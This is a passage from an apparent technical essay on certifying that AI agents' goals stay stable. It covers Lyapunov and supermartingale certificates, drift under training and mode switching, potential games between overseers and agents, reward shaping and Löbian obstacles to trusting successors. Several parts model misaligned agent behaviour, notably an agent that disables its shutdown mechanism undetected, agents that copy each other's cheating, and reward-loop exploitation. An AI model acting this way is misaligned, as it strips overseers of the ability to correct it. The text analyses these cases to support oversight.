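When the policy is a neural network, they add a second network to the learned value function and train the sum to meet the condition at sampled states. They tested this on a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so it must swing back and forth to gain momentum. Earlier certificates typically covered only a small area around the upright position. With M = 15, the new condition held for policies from three training algorithms at all 10,000 test states, which were drawn from the full range of positions and speeds. For a pole on a moving cart, with M = 20, it held for policies from two algorithms at all 1,000,000 test states.

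As with barrier networks, passing at sampled states does not prove that every state would pass. If 10,000 randomly chosen states all pass, one can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 states would fail. The method also leaves out a small ball around the target, because trained policies often settle near the target without reaching it.

To get proofs, Long and colleagues trained a controller and its certificate together and ran a verification program over the whole region. Looking three steps ahead instead of one raised the volume of the certified region from 42.9 to 89.6 for a pendulum. The gain was about 10% for a path-following task and for a simplified drone with six state variables. Verification took longer, and the certified region is no longer forward invariant, so a trajectory that starts in it still converges to the target but may leave the region on the way. If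 M is the number of steps looked ahead, a similar certificate for goals would let an agent's drift from its goals rise for up to M − 1 steps before it had to fall below its earlier value, which may be long enough for the agent to do harm.

### Certificates for random systems

The theorem of Long and colleagues applies to systems without randomness. Random disturbances can raise V on any step, so one can usually only require V to fall on average. This makes V a supermartingale, and its level sets are no longer forward invariant. One can instead prove an upper bound on the probability that V ever gets high.

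Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use this to show that a system will reach a target region without first entering an unsafe one, with probability at least p. V must meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 wherever the system may start.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target region, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected next value is lower than its present value by at least some fixed ε above zero.

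For p = 0.9, V must be at least 10 at every unsafe state. To see why this is enough, suppose a gambler starts with £1, can't go into debt and plays only games that are fair or worse. If the chance of ever reaching £10 were more than one in ten, a gambler who stopped at £10 would end with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in such games. For the same reason, V has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever climbing from 1 to 10. The fourth condition also limits how long the system can run. V starts at 1 or less, falls by ε per step on average and can't go below zero, so the expected time until the system reaches the target or V reaches 10 is at most 1/ε steps.

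The bound covers the whole infinite run. A separate guarantee for each step would be much weaker, since a 0.1% chance of failure per step becomes about a 63% chance of at least one failure over 1,000 independent steps.

Žikelić and colleagues trained two neural networks together, a policy and V, and used a verifier to check V on a fine grid with a margin for the gaps between grid points. The highest probabilities they could verify were 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for a pendulum with random disturbances, and 90.4% for steering around two obstacles. They also tried to certify policies that had received only a fifth as much initial training. They found no certificate for any of the three tasks when the policy was held fixed, but certified two of them, at 96.7% and 80.9%, when the algorithm could adjust the policy as well. Finding a certificate may therefore require changing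 the agent, which is easier before deployment than after.

With the right reward, reinforcement learning can supply the certificate. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for every step the system spends in a target region and 0 for every other step. They define W as the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), minus the value of the current state. In their example, x starts at 100 and halves at each step, with a small random disturbance, so it reaches the target region between −1 and 1 in seven steps and stays there. With γ = 0.9, W is 5.22 at the start, 4.69 after one step and 4.10 after two, and it reaches 0 when x enters the region. W falls because each step brings the future reward one step closer, so that reward is discounted one time fewer.

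Abate and colleagues extend this to any requirement that can be written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "visit a and b again and again and never touch a hole". They checked it on a 20-by-20 grid where a move goes sideways a third of the time. For each of eight requirements, they took one policy that meets it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. The conditions held for all eight good policies and failed for all eight bad ones, including one that had an 83% chance of success. The grid was small enough for them to calculate the value function exactly. Any larger problem would need a neural network to approximate it, which they leave to future work.

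So far, proofs about continuous random systems work only for small systems. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method that handles larger systems than earlier methods could, but reports a practical limit of about five dimensions. A language model with fixed weights that keeps notes is also a frozen policy, so a certificate could in principle show that its goal will not drift through its notes. But its state has thousands of dimensions, and the probability bound requires knowing how likely each disturbance is, including everything users might type.

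### When the policy changes

A certificate applies to one update rule, and changing the policy changes the rule. In the system x′ = 2x + u, let V = x². Under the policy u = −1.28x, which is optimal for γ = 0.5, V falls by 48% at each step. If a policy update replaces it with u = −0.92x, the optimal policy for γ = 0.3, V rises by 17% at each step, even though the proof for the old policy was correct.

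Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, state this limit explicitly. They study policies that steer the whole distribution of a random system's states towards a target distribution, such as a desired spread of running speeds for a robot. One of their theorems concerns a Lyapunov function whose decrease developers have estimated from data, without a model of the system. The true decrease is at least the estimated one, minus an allowance for errors in the estimate and in what the policy observes about the current distribution. For example, if the estimated decrease is always at least a fifth of the distance to the target, and the errors total at most 0.05, the theorem guarantees a decrease only at distances above 0.25.

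The theorem assumes that the policy stays fixed throughout deployment. Shen and colleagues write that it does not establish stability while the policy and its Lyapunov function are being updated, and that stability during exploration needs further guarantees. They checked their certificates on a simple linear example but did not compute them for the simulated running robot in their main experiment.

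Some methods train a Lyapunov function V alongside a changing policy. In *MSACL*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025) label stretches of recorded experience by whether the state approached the target fast enough, train a network on these labels to act as V, and then favour policy changes that make V fall faster. This worked better than standard reinforcement learning and earlier Lyapunov-based methods on six control tasks. But the method doesn't certify the resulting policy, because V is always fitted to an earlier version of the policy and, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a neural V of this kind lacks strict formal guarantees.

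It is safer to keep the old policy running until a verifier has approved the new one. Long and colleagues cite 2017 work by Felix Berkenkamp and others that combines a statistical model of the system with Lyapunov verification, so that the policy can improve while stability holds with high probability. An agent that learns all the time would need a new proof for each update and would have to pause learning whenever no proof was available. Each proof would also be about how the agent behaves in a modelled world, so it would not show that learning had left the agent's goal unchanged.

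### Training loss as a Lyapunov function

Addressing drift in the goal requires treating the learner itself as the system. Most neural networks learn by some form of gradient descent. The training loss L measures how badly the network does according to its feedback, and each step moves the parameters θ in the direction that reduces L fastest: θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. If the steps are small enough, the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero. L is therefore a natural Lyapunov function for learning, and developers already compute it.

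Suppose a single parameter θ stands for the agent's goal, and θ = 3 fits the feedback best. The loss is L = (θ − 3)²/2. Its gradient is θ − 3, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to 3 by |1 − η|. With η = 0.5, the distance halves at each step. With η = 2.5, the parameter overshoots, and the distance grows by half at each step.

Now suppose the reference goal, the one the agent's owners actually want, is at 0. The parameter starts at 1 and η is 0.5.

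| Step | Parameter | Squared distance to feedback target (3) | Squared distance to reference goal (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| Limit | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The squared distance to 3 meets every condition for a Lyapunov function, which proves that the parameter converges to 3. But 3 is the value that the feedback rewards, and every step towards it takes the parameter further from the reference goal.

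Tests during training may not reveal the problem. If the parameter starts at 10, it moves to 6.5 and then 4.75. These steps bring it closer to both targets, so an early check would suggest that training is moving the agent toward its owners' goal. If it starts at −3, it lands exactly on the reference goal after one step and then moves on to 1.5 and 2.25. The loss falls throughout, so it doesn't show that the version after the first step was the right one.

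The certificate is still useful if one also knows how wrong the feedback is. The distance from the agent's goal to the reference goal is at most the distance from the agent's goal to the feedback target plus the distance from the feedback target to the reference goal. In the example, the first term is 2/2ⁿ after n steps, and the second is always 3. Training can make the first term arbitrarily small. Nothing in the training run measures the second term, which depends on how well the feedback expresses what the owners want.

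Practical training also estimates the gradient from random batches of data, so the loss can rise on a given step. If the noise in each estimate has variance s², the expected squared distance to 3 after a step is a quarter of its current value plus s²/4. The expected squared distance therefore falls only while the current value is above s²/3, and the parameter then keeps fluctuating around 3. Smaller steps reduce the fluctuations but do not move their centre towards 0.

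All this assumes that the feedback target is fixed. Suppose people rate the agent and their tastes adapt to it, so that the target is always 1 beyond the parameter's current value. Each step then moves the parameter by 0.5, but the squared distance to the current target stays at 1, so the parameter drifts without limit even though this quantity never increases. A similar problem arises when the feedback comes from another system that is also learning.

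### Switching between stable modes

Developers also change the feedback on purpose, for instance when they train a model first to be helpful and then to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose they train a single parameter with feedback whose target alternates between 3 and 0, and each step halves the parameter's distance to the current target. If the parameter starts at 1, it moves to 2, then back to 1, and repeats this cycle forever, even though every step lowers the loss in use at the time.

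Switching can do more damage than this, even if every mode has the same target. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers, (x, y), and the target is (0, 0). Mode A replaces the state with (0, 2x), and mode B replaces it with (2y, 0). Either mode alone brings any state to the target within two steps. From (1, 0), for example, mode A gives (0, 2) and then (0, 0). But if the system alternates between A and B, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and grows without bound.

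Each mode has its own Lyapunov function, 5x² + y² for A and x² + 5y² for B. At (1, 0), A's function is 5, and A's step lowers it to 4. At the new point, B's function is 20, and B's step lowers it to 16, but A's function is then 80. The active function falls by at least a fifth at every step, but each switch between modes can multiply the active function's value by five, so the two correct certificates don't combine into one for the whole system.

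One remedy is a common Lyapunov function, a single V that decreases in every mode. If one exists, the system is stable however it switches. In the example, x² + y² would be a common Lyapunov function if the factor 2 were 0.9. With the factor 2, no common function exists, because it would have to keep decreasing while the state grew.

The other remedy is a minimum dwell time, which keeps the system in each mode long enough for the fall in V to offset its jump at the next switch. V falls by at least a fifth per step and a switch multiplies it by at most five, so eight steps between switches are enough (5 × 0.8⁸ is about 0.84, which is below 1). Two steps would be enough here, because each mode reaches the target in two. Dwell-time bounds are often larger than necessary because they are calculated from the worst case at every switch.

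A common Lyapunov function would suit an agent's owners better than a dwell time, because it would hold for any order of training stages. But it requires every stage to move the agent towards the same goal. A dwell time requires someone to control when the agent switches, which becomes harder if the agent makes that decision.

### Agents that choose their own objectives

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) analyses AI agents that run physical systems such as vehicles. It defines agency as the authority to change parts of the control system while that system is running, and distinguishes five levels, each including the powers of those below it.

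| Level | What the agent may change | Resulting system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Fixed |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | Varies over time |
| 3 | Which of several given controllers or tools it uses | Switches between modes |
| 4 | How its tools and components are connected | Changes structure as it runs |
| 5 | Its objective | Changes what it optimises |

Eslami and Yu treat goal re-planning, the fifth level, as a change to the Lyapunov structure itself. At the lower levels, designers can fix a target and check whether learning or switching stops the system from reaching it. If the agent changes its objective, the quantity that should fall also changes, so a certificate for the old objective no longer applies. They propose letting the agent choose only from a set of admissible goals, which people must define in advance.

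Their first theorem combines the second and third levels. Within each mode, V falls at a rate g. Learning at speed ρ reduces that rate by Lρ, where L measures how sensitive V is to the parameters, and each switch multiplies V by at most ν. The system is stable if the average time between switches is more than ln ν/(g − Lρ). In their simulation, g is 0.609 per second, ν is 2.2 and L is 0.8. Without learning, the required time is 1.30 seconds, and the simulated system became unstable at about that value. With ρ = 0.15, the required time is 1.61 seconds. Above ρ = 0.76, the denominator is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee however rarely the agent switches.

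Delays in reasoning or in tool calls use up the same margin. Eslami and Yu treat it as a stability budget, in which g must exceed the combined effect of learning, delay, switching and changes to the objective. They simulated one case with 0.217 of the budget left over, which converged, and one that exceeded the budget by 4.662, which diverged, although both modes were stable on their own. In the second case the agent learned faster, switched more often and had longer delays, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Further simulations varied only the dwell time and the delay, and confirmed that longer delays require slower switching.

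An agent that always picks the mode with the highest current score may switch too often. Eslami and Yu propose that it switch from mode A to mode B only when B's score exceeds A's by a margin h, and switch back only when A's score exceeds B's by h. If the difference between the scores changes by at most m per second, at least 2h/m seconds must pass between switches. Designers can add this rule without understanding how the agent computes its scores.

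Their broadest theorem also treats the agent's goal as part of the state and concludes that the whole state converges, including the goal. But its assumptions conflict. V must be positive whenever the goal is away from its resting value. With the goal held fixed, changes in the machine and the agent's memory must also reduce V in proportion to its size. If the goal is fixed away from its resting value, V has a positive minimum over all conditions of the machine and memory. At that minimum, no change in the machine or memory can reduce V, so the second assumption fails.

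Letting V measure only the machine and the memory can repair the proof, but the theorem then no longer shows where the goal ends up. The first theorem avoids the conflict because its V measures only the physical state. It shows that this state converges, while designers must assume that the agent's parameters stay somewhere within a given set. The theorem also requires every mode to share the same resting point, so it does not cover a new objective that moves the target. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants in their conditions may be hard to establish for language models, and that they do not model misread instructions.

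### The effect of a steady push

A goal may also face constant pressure in one direction, for example if users reward an agent for flattering them. This is the earlier case of a contraction with a constant error. If correction removes a fraction k of the drift at each step and the pressure adds p, the drift settles at p/k. With k = 0.5 and p = 0.1, it settles at 0.2.

Doubling the rate of correction or halving the push halves the final error. Only removing the push brings the error to zero, and it does so at any rate of correction. So if the push comes from an incentive, changing the incentive can eliminate an error that more correction would only reduce.

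The learner with the wrong feedback target fits the same formula. Its rule, θ′ = θ − 0.5(θ − 3), is the same as θ′ = 0.5θ + 1.5, so the learner behaves like one with the right target and a steady push of 1.5. Stronger training (a larger k) leaves the final error at 3, because the push grows in proportion to k. With an added outside push of 0.1, the learner settles at 3.2, and raising k to 1 only reduces this to 3.1.

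The standard way to cancel a constant push is integral control. The controller keeps a running total of past errors and adds a correction in proportion to that total. The total keeps changing while any measured error remains, so the system can come to rest only where the measured error is zero. In the example with k = 0.5 and p = 0.1, adding a tenth of each error to the stored correction eventually brings the drift to zero instead of 0.2. The method requires measuring the distance to the reference goal. If that measurement is 3 too low, integral control will bring the drift to 3 and hold it there.

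## Potential functions when several agents learn at once

The systems that correct an agent often learn too. An overseer changes its checks in response to what the agent does, the agent adapts to the checks, and other agents adapt to both. Each learner may have a certificate that is sound while the others stay fixed, but the others keep changing. In some games, a single function, called a potential function, rises whenever any player improves its own position. It works for the whole group much as a Lyapunov function works for one system.

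### One function for every player

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games. A game has an exact potential if there is one function Φ of the combined actions such that, whenever one player alone switches action, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, write the condition as

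Φ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Φ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff, sᵢ and s′ᵢ are its old and new actions, and s₋ᵢ denotes the other players' actions. If players have costs instead of payoffs, Φ falls by exactly as much as the mover's cost does.

Suppose players move one at a time and switch actions only when this raises their own payoff. Every switch then raises Φ. A finite game has finitely many combinations of actions, so Φ has finitely many values and cannot rise forever. The switching must therefore end, and it ends at a Nash equilibrium, a combination where no player can gain by switching alone. The proof is similar to using a ranking function to show that a computer program terminates, and it holds whatever order the players move in.

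For example, suppose two drivers choose between two roads, and each driver's delay equals the number of cars on their road. A road with n cars adds 1 + 2 + … + n to the potential, a construction from Robert Rosenthal's 1973 work on congestion. When both drivers take the same road, each has a delay of 2 and the potential is 1 + 2 = 3. If one of them moves to the empty road, that driver's delay falls from 2 to 1 and the potential falls from 3 to 1 + 1 = 2, a drop of 1 in each. The drivers' total delay falls by 2 because the driver who stayed also benefits, so total delay is not an exact potential for this game.

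The proof fails if players move simultaneously. If both drivers leave the crowded road at once, they end up together on the other one, the potential is still 3, and they can keep switching forever. Learning algorithms usually update all players at once, so they need a separate proof. Papadimitriou and Piliouras give one for replicator dynamics, a continuous-time rule in which the probability of an action grows faster the more its payoff exceeds the player's average. Under this rule, the potential of a potential game rises until the players' strategies stop changing. The step-by-step version of the rule, called multiplicative weights, can behave chaotically when its steps are large, even in potential games with two players and two actions.

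Even if some function falls whenever a system moves, small errors can sometimes carry the system back to where it started. The mathematician Charles Conley gave the example of a square in which every point on the edge is at rest and every other point moves straight down, so height falls whenever anything moves. But a series of tiny errors can push the state along the bottom edge, up one side and then to a point just below the top edge, from which it descends again. Papadimitriou and Piliouras prove that errors that are small enough cannot cause such a round trip in a potential game under replicator dynamics.

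### When improvements go round in circles

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose both show heads. The other player gains 2 by switching to tails, going from −1 to 1. The matcher then gains 2 by switching to tails, the other player gains 2 by going back to heads, and the matcher gains 2 by doing the same. Both players show heads again. An exact potential would rise by 8 over these four moves, but it must have the same value whenever the actions are the same, so this game has no exact potential.

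In a game with an exact potential, if players switch actions one at a time and end up where they started, the gains of the players who switched add up to zero. Changing a single payoff slightly breaks this equality, so exact potentials are rare. The proof that improvements end needs only a weaker function that rises, by any amount, whenever a player gains by switching. Matching pennies has no such function, because its improving switches form a cycle. With random payoffs, one in eight games with two players and two actions each has such a cycle, because two of the 16 possible patterns of preferred switches are cycles.

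In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time. Let a be the amount by which the matcher's probability of heads exceeds one half, and b the same for the other player. The matcher gains by favoring the side the other player favors, while the other player gains by favoring the opposite side from the matcher. If a changes at rate b, and b at rate −a, then a² + b² stays constant and the players circle the equilibrium forever.

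Replicator dynamics conserve a different quantity in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If such a game has an equilibrium that gives every action some probability, the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from the equilibrium to the players' current strategies stays constant. As with the frictionless pendulum, this conserved quantity keeps players near the equilibrium if they start near it, but also prevents them from reaching the equilibrium. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof covers a wide family of learning rules, even when the two players use different ones.

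If the players instead learn in steps, they can spiral outwards. If a′ = a + 0.1b and b′ = b − 0.1a, then a′² + b′² = 1.01(a² + b²), so the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% per round. Players who start at a distance of 0.1 reach 0.5 after about 320 rounds, and at that distance one of them may be showing the same side every time. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, point out that the standard rules of this family move away from the equilibrium, although people often describe them as converging. Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, describe how multiplicative weights drives players to the edge of the strategy space, where their strategies fluctuate erratically.

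People speak of convergence because averages over time approach the equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Piliouras compare this to saying that the moon converges to the Earth. Bailey and Piliouras prove that in games where each player has two actions, players who learn by gradient descent do almost as well per round in the long run as they would have with the best fixed strategy, even while their strategies move away from equilibrium. An audit that averaged an agent's behaviour over a year could similarly miss that the agent was far from its intended behaviour in most weeks.

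A different learning rule can restore convergence. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) analyses a rule in which players look a step ahead before updating. The divergence from equilibrium falls until the players are close to it, and from there the rule is a contraction. The proof assumes a zero-sum game with a single equilibrium. A certificate for several learners therefore depends on their learning rule as well as their goals.

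### The limits of any learning rule

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under a strict definition of convergence, no learning rule of a certain kind converges in every game. The rules it covers are deterministic and continuous, and they leave players where they are once they reach an equilibrium. Such a rule counts as convergent only if it has a continuous Lyapunov function that falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. The paper gives a game with two players and three actions each for which no rule meets this definition.

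The equilibria of that game form a closed loop, and the space of all strategies has no holes. If V existed, the rule would carry the whole space into an arbitrarily thin band around the loop without moving the loop. This is impossible for the same reason that a rubber sheet stretched across a hoop can't be pulled onto the hoop without tearing.

The game is degenerate, meaning that its continuous loop of equilibria depends on numerical coincidences among the payoffs. For every nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that converges. Under this rule, the players move straight towards one chosen equilibrium, and V is their squared distance from it. But the equilibrium has to be found first, and no known method does that efficiently in general.

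The theorem extends to approximate equilibria, where each player is within some small ε of its best payoff. The extended theorem also covers a range of games around the original one, so it no longer depends on a coincidence, but it requires players to stay put at every approximate equilibrium. Calculations in an earlier version of the paper, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), show that it holds for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The theorem does not apply to random rules. A rule that jumps to a random point at every step will eventually get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, but this may take exponentially long.

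An overseer and an agent may also not know each other's payoffs. Milionis and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that learning rules in which each player knows only its own payoffs can fail to converge, even in games with a single equilibrium.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, show that the impossibility depends on requiring V to be constant on each connected set of equilibria. Without this requirement, convergent rules with Lyapunov functions exist in every game, but the known ones are too hard to compute. They also prove that if an efficiently computable rule converged in every game and had an efficiently computable Lyapunov function, the problem classes PPAD and CLS would be the same. PPAD contains the problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium, and computer scientists widely believe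 that CLS is smaller, so such a rule probably does not exist.

The proof uses the rule and its Lyapunov function to turn the search for an equilibrium into a local search, in which a program improves a score until it no longer can. The theorem applies even if the rule would need exponentially many steps to converge. Biggar and colleagues conjecture a similar result for rules without a computable Lyapunov function, but they show that a common method of proof is unlikely to settle it. The proved result matters more to an agent's owners, because they cannot use a certificate that nobody can evaluate.

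A decreasing function always exists for some choice of target. Conley proved that every continuous system on a closed and bounded space has a function that falls everywhere outside the chain recurrent set, which contains the states the system can return to if arbitrarily small errors are allowed. Papadimitriou and Piliouras show that in matching pennies under replicator dynamics, this set is the whole space, so the function is constant and cannot be used to prove anything. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) describes a more concrete target called a sink equilibrium, a group of action combinations that improving moves can never leave. In matching pennies, all four combinations belong to one such group.

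### An overseer and an agent

If an overseer and an agent always receive the same payoff, that payoff is an exact potential, so any sequence of improvements made one at a time must end. The off-switch game, an expected-utility model of shutdown, assumes this common payoff. However, a common payoff means that the agent already wants what the overseer wants. The potential shows that their actions will settle if their goals agree, but it gives no reason to expect that their goals will continue to agree.

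Now suppose their interests conflict over shutdown. The agent can keep its shutdown mechanism intact or disable it, and the overseer can inspect it or not. The overseer loses 1 whenever it inspects and 3 whenever the agent disables the mechanism undetected. The agent gains 1 if it disables the mechanism undetected and loses 2 if caught. The table gives the overseer's payoff first.

| | Agent keeps the mechanism | Agent disables it |
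|---|---|---|
| Overseer does not inspect | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| Overseer inspects | −1, 0 | −1, −2 |

If the overseer does not inspect, the agent gains 1 by disabling the mechanism. The overseer then gains 2 by inspecting, the agent gains 2 by restoring the mechanism, and the overseer gains 1 by no longer inspecting. Both are back where they started, but the gains from their moves add up to 6, so this game has no potential function.

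Convergence would not solve the overseer's problem either, because at the only equilibrium the overseer inspects a third of the time and the agent disables the mechanism a third of the time. Making inspection free would help more. The overseer would then gain nothing by stopping, and improvements would end with the overseer inspecting and the mechanism intact.

A game can have a potential even when the players' interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Switching from cooperation to defection gains a player exactly 1 whatever the other player does, so the number of defectors is an exact potential. It rises until both players defect, leaving each worse off than if both had cooperated.

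A bad equilibrium can be stable even when the players want the same thing. Suppose an overseer and an agent each receive 10 if both adopt a new reporting procedure, 1 if both keep the old one, and 0 if they use different ones. If they start with the old procedure, neither gains by switching alone, so they keep it and receive 1 each. A potential function proves that the players will reach some equilibrium, but somebody still has to check whether that equilibrium is acceptable.

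### Changing a reward without changing the best behaviour

So far, the payoffs have stayed fixed while behaviour changed. Potential functions can also show that a change in an agent's reward leaves its best behaviour the same. Developers often use reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress, because the reward for finishing a task comes too rarely to learn from. But in a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received a bonus for progress and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

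Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identify a form of bonus that avoids this. Choose any bounded function Φ of the state, and pay γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. The discounted total of these bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels. The agent's starting state s₀ does not depend on its policy, so the bonuses change every policy's total reward by the same amount and do not change which policy is best.

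Suppose that Φ is 0 at the start and 10 at a landmark, and γ is 0.9. Riding to the landmark earns a bonus of 9. Riding back brings a penalty of 10, which one step of discounting reduces to 9, so the loop earns nothing. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, leads in some environment to a best policy that is worse under the original rewards. Developers who use such a change therefore need to know more about the environment.

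The theorem concerns only the best policy, so an agent that is still learning may behave differently with the bonus than without it. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note that the original guarantee covers only a single agent. In a game, the same cancellation works for each player while the other players' policies stay fixed, so shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged. However, shaping does not ensure that the players will learn to reach an equilibrium.

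The theorem implies that two reward functions with very different values can have the same best policies, so a measure of goal drift that compared them number by number would raise false alarms. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising every change of reward that preserves the best policies in a given task. These results apply to explicitly written reward functions, not to goals hidden in a network's weights.

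### Stable alone, unstable together

Two learners can also destabilise each other without playing a game, if each one's updates depend on the other's state. Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, studies a company that runs several AI models that keep adapting. Each model corrects its own deviation from a validated state at rate α. The models also share a target, and each compensates for the others' deviations with strength γ (a coupling strength here, not a discount factor), moving down when the others are too high.

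If two agents have deviations x and y, self-correction 0.1 and coupling 0.15, then x changes at the rate −0.1x − 0.15y, and y at the rate −0.1y − 0.15x. If either deviation stays fixed, the other settles at a value that overcompensates for it. For example, if y stays at 1, x settles at −1.5, and if x then stays at −1.5, y settles at 2.25.

Subtracting the two equations shows that the difference x − y grows at a rate of −0.1 + 0.15 = 0.05, so it doubles about every 14 units of time. If the agents start at 0.01 and −0.01, they reach about 1.5 and −1.5 after 100 units. Their average stays at zero, so a monitor that tracked only the average would not detect that the agents had moved apart.

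Nagaraj proves that such a group is stable if γ is below α/|λ|, where λ is the most negative eigenvalue of the matrix that records who influences whom. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a pattern that it otherwise leaves unchanged. With α = 0.10, the threshold for two agents is 0.10, because the pattern in which they deviate by equal and opposite amounts has the eigenvalue −1. The table gives the thresholds for five agents with the same α. The certified values are derived using half the sum of the squared deviations as a joint Lyapunov function V.

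| Network | True threshold | Certified threshold | Threshold found in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent influences every other | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.404 |
| Ring of neighbours | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| Star with one central agent | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.100 |

In the star, the certificate fails for couplings γ between 0.08 and 0.10, although the group is stable there. With γ = 0.09, the central agent at 2 and the other four at −1, V is 4 and rising at a rate of 0.1, even though all the deviations eventually die out. Nagaraj suggests a weighted function to cover this range. If the central agent has four times the weight of each outer one, the weighted sum falls for every coupling below 0.10.

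A certificate that passes an unstable group is more dangerous than one that fails a stable group. Nagaraj corrects a sign error in an earlier version of the theorem, according to which the instability came from all agents deviating together. That pattern dies out fastest, at a rate of 0.25 in the example with two agents. The paper also discards an earlier formula that put the threshold at 0.20 for every network and so would have passed the unstable pair in this example.

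Nagaraj also rejects a daily check in which firms would prove that V satisfies a certain inequality at the models' current weights. Whenever the coupling is within the certified range, the inequality holds at every possible state, and by the widest margin when the weights have grown enormous. Nagaraj therefore proposes certifying the coupling each time the configuration changes, although the paper's section on governance still describes the daily proofs.

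In one simulation, joint monitoring detected a disturbance that individual monitoring missed, largely because the joint alarm had a lower threshold. Ten uncoupled agents each received the same small, constant push. Their combined V set off the joint alarm, which was set at 1.5 times the normal level, but no agent set off its own alarm, which was set at twice the normal level. If the individual alarms had also been set at 1.5 times the normal level, nine of the ten agents would have set them off. Adding the agents together still helps, because independent noise partly cancels and the joint alarm can be tighter without raising more false alarms.

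All these results assume that the equations are linear and that every agent corrects itself at the same rate. Nagaraj writes that the simulations check the algebra and are not evidence about real models. The state could stand for a small set of adjustable parameters or a summary statistic, but somebody would have to show that it tracks the models' goals.

Agents built on language models can also copy each other's cheating, which gives the coupling the opposite sign. The danger is then that the agents deviate together, and this shared deviation grows whenever γ exceeds α, whatever the network. The group in which every agent influences every other could tolerate a coupling of 0.40 when its members compensated for each other, but only 0.10 when they copied each other.

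## Logical proofs that a successor can be trusted

The learners discussed so far change by adjusting numbers. An agent can also change by writing a new program to take over its work, and that program may later write another. The agent's owners can't list the possible updates in advance, because the agent decides what to build. One response is to make the agent produce the certificate, by allowing it to build a successor only after proving that the successor will serve the same goal.

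Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this approach in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it builds agents like itself, the way copies of one tile cover a floor. The problem, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes it, is how the first agent can trust that the later ones have goals similar to its own.

### An agent that acts only on proof

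Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal G, which is a statement about the world such as "the reactor never overheats", and a theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules for proving statements. It takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action leads to G. Otherwise it falls back on a default, such as leaving the reactor off.

Building a successor is also an action, so it needs such a proof. Suppose the successor follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The parent usually can't predict what the successor will do, and if it could, it would have little reason to build the successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with turning this into the Vingean principle, which requires the parent to base its trust on reasoning about the successor's properties, not on predicting its actions.

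The parent does know that the successor will open a valve only if T proves that opening it leads to G. To approve the successor, the parent must be able to infer from such a proof that opening the valve does lead to G, and likewise for every other action the successor might take. The parent therefore has to prove, inside T, that T is sound for statements of this kind, meaning that any it proves are true.

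### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a theory T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T also proves P. His theorem applies to every theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. No consistent theory of this kind can therefore prove that every statement it proves is true.

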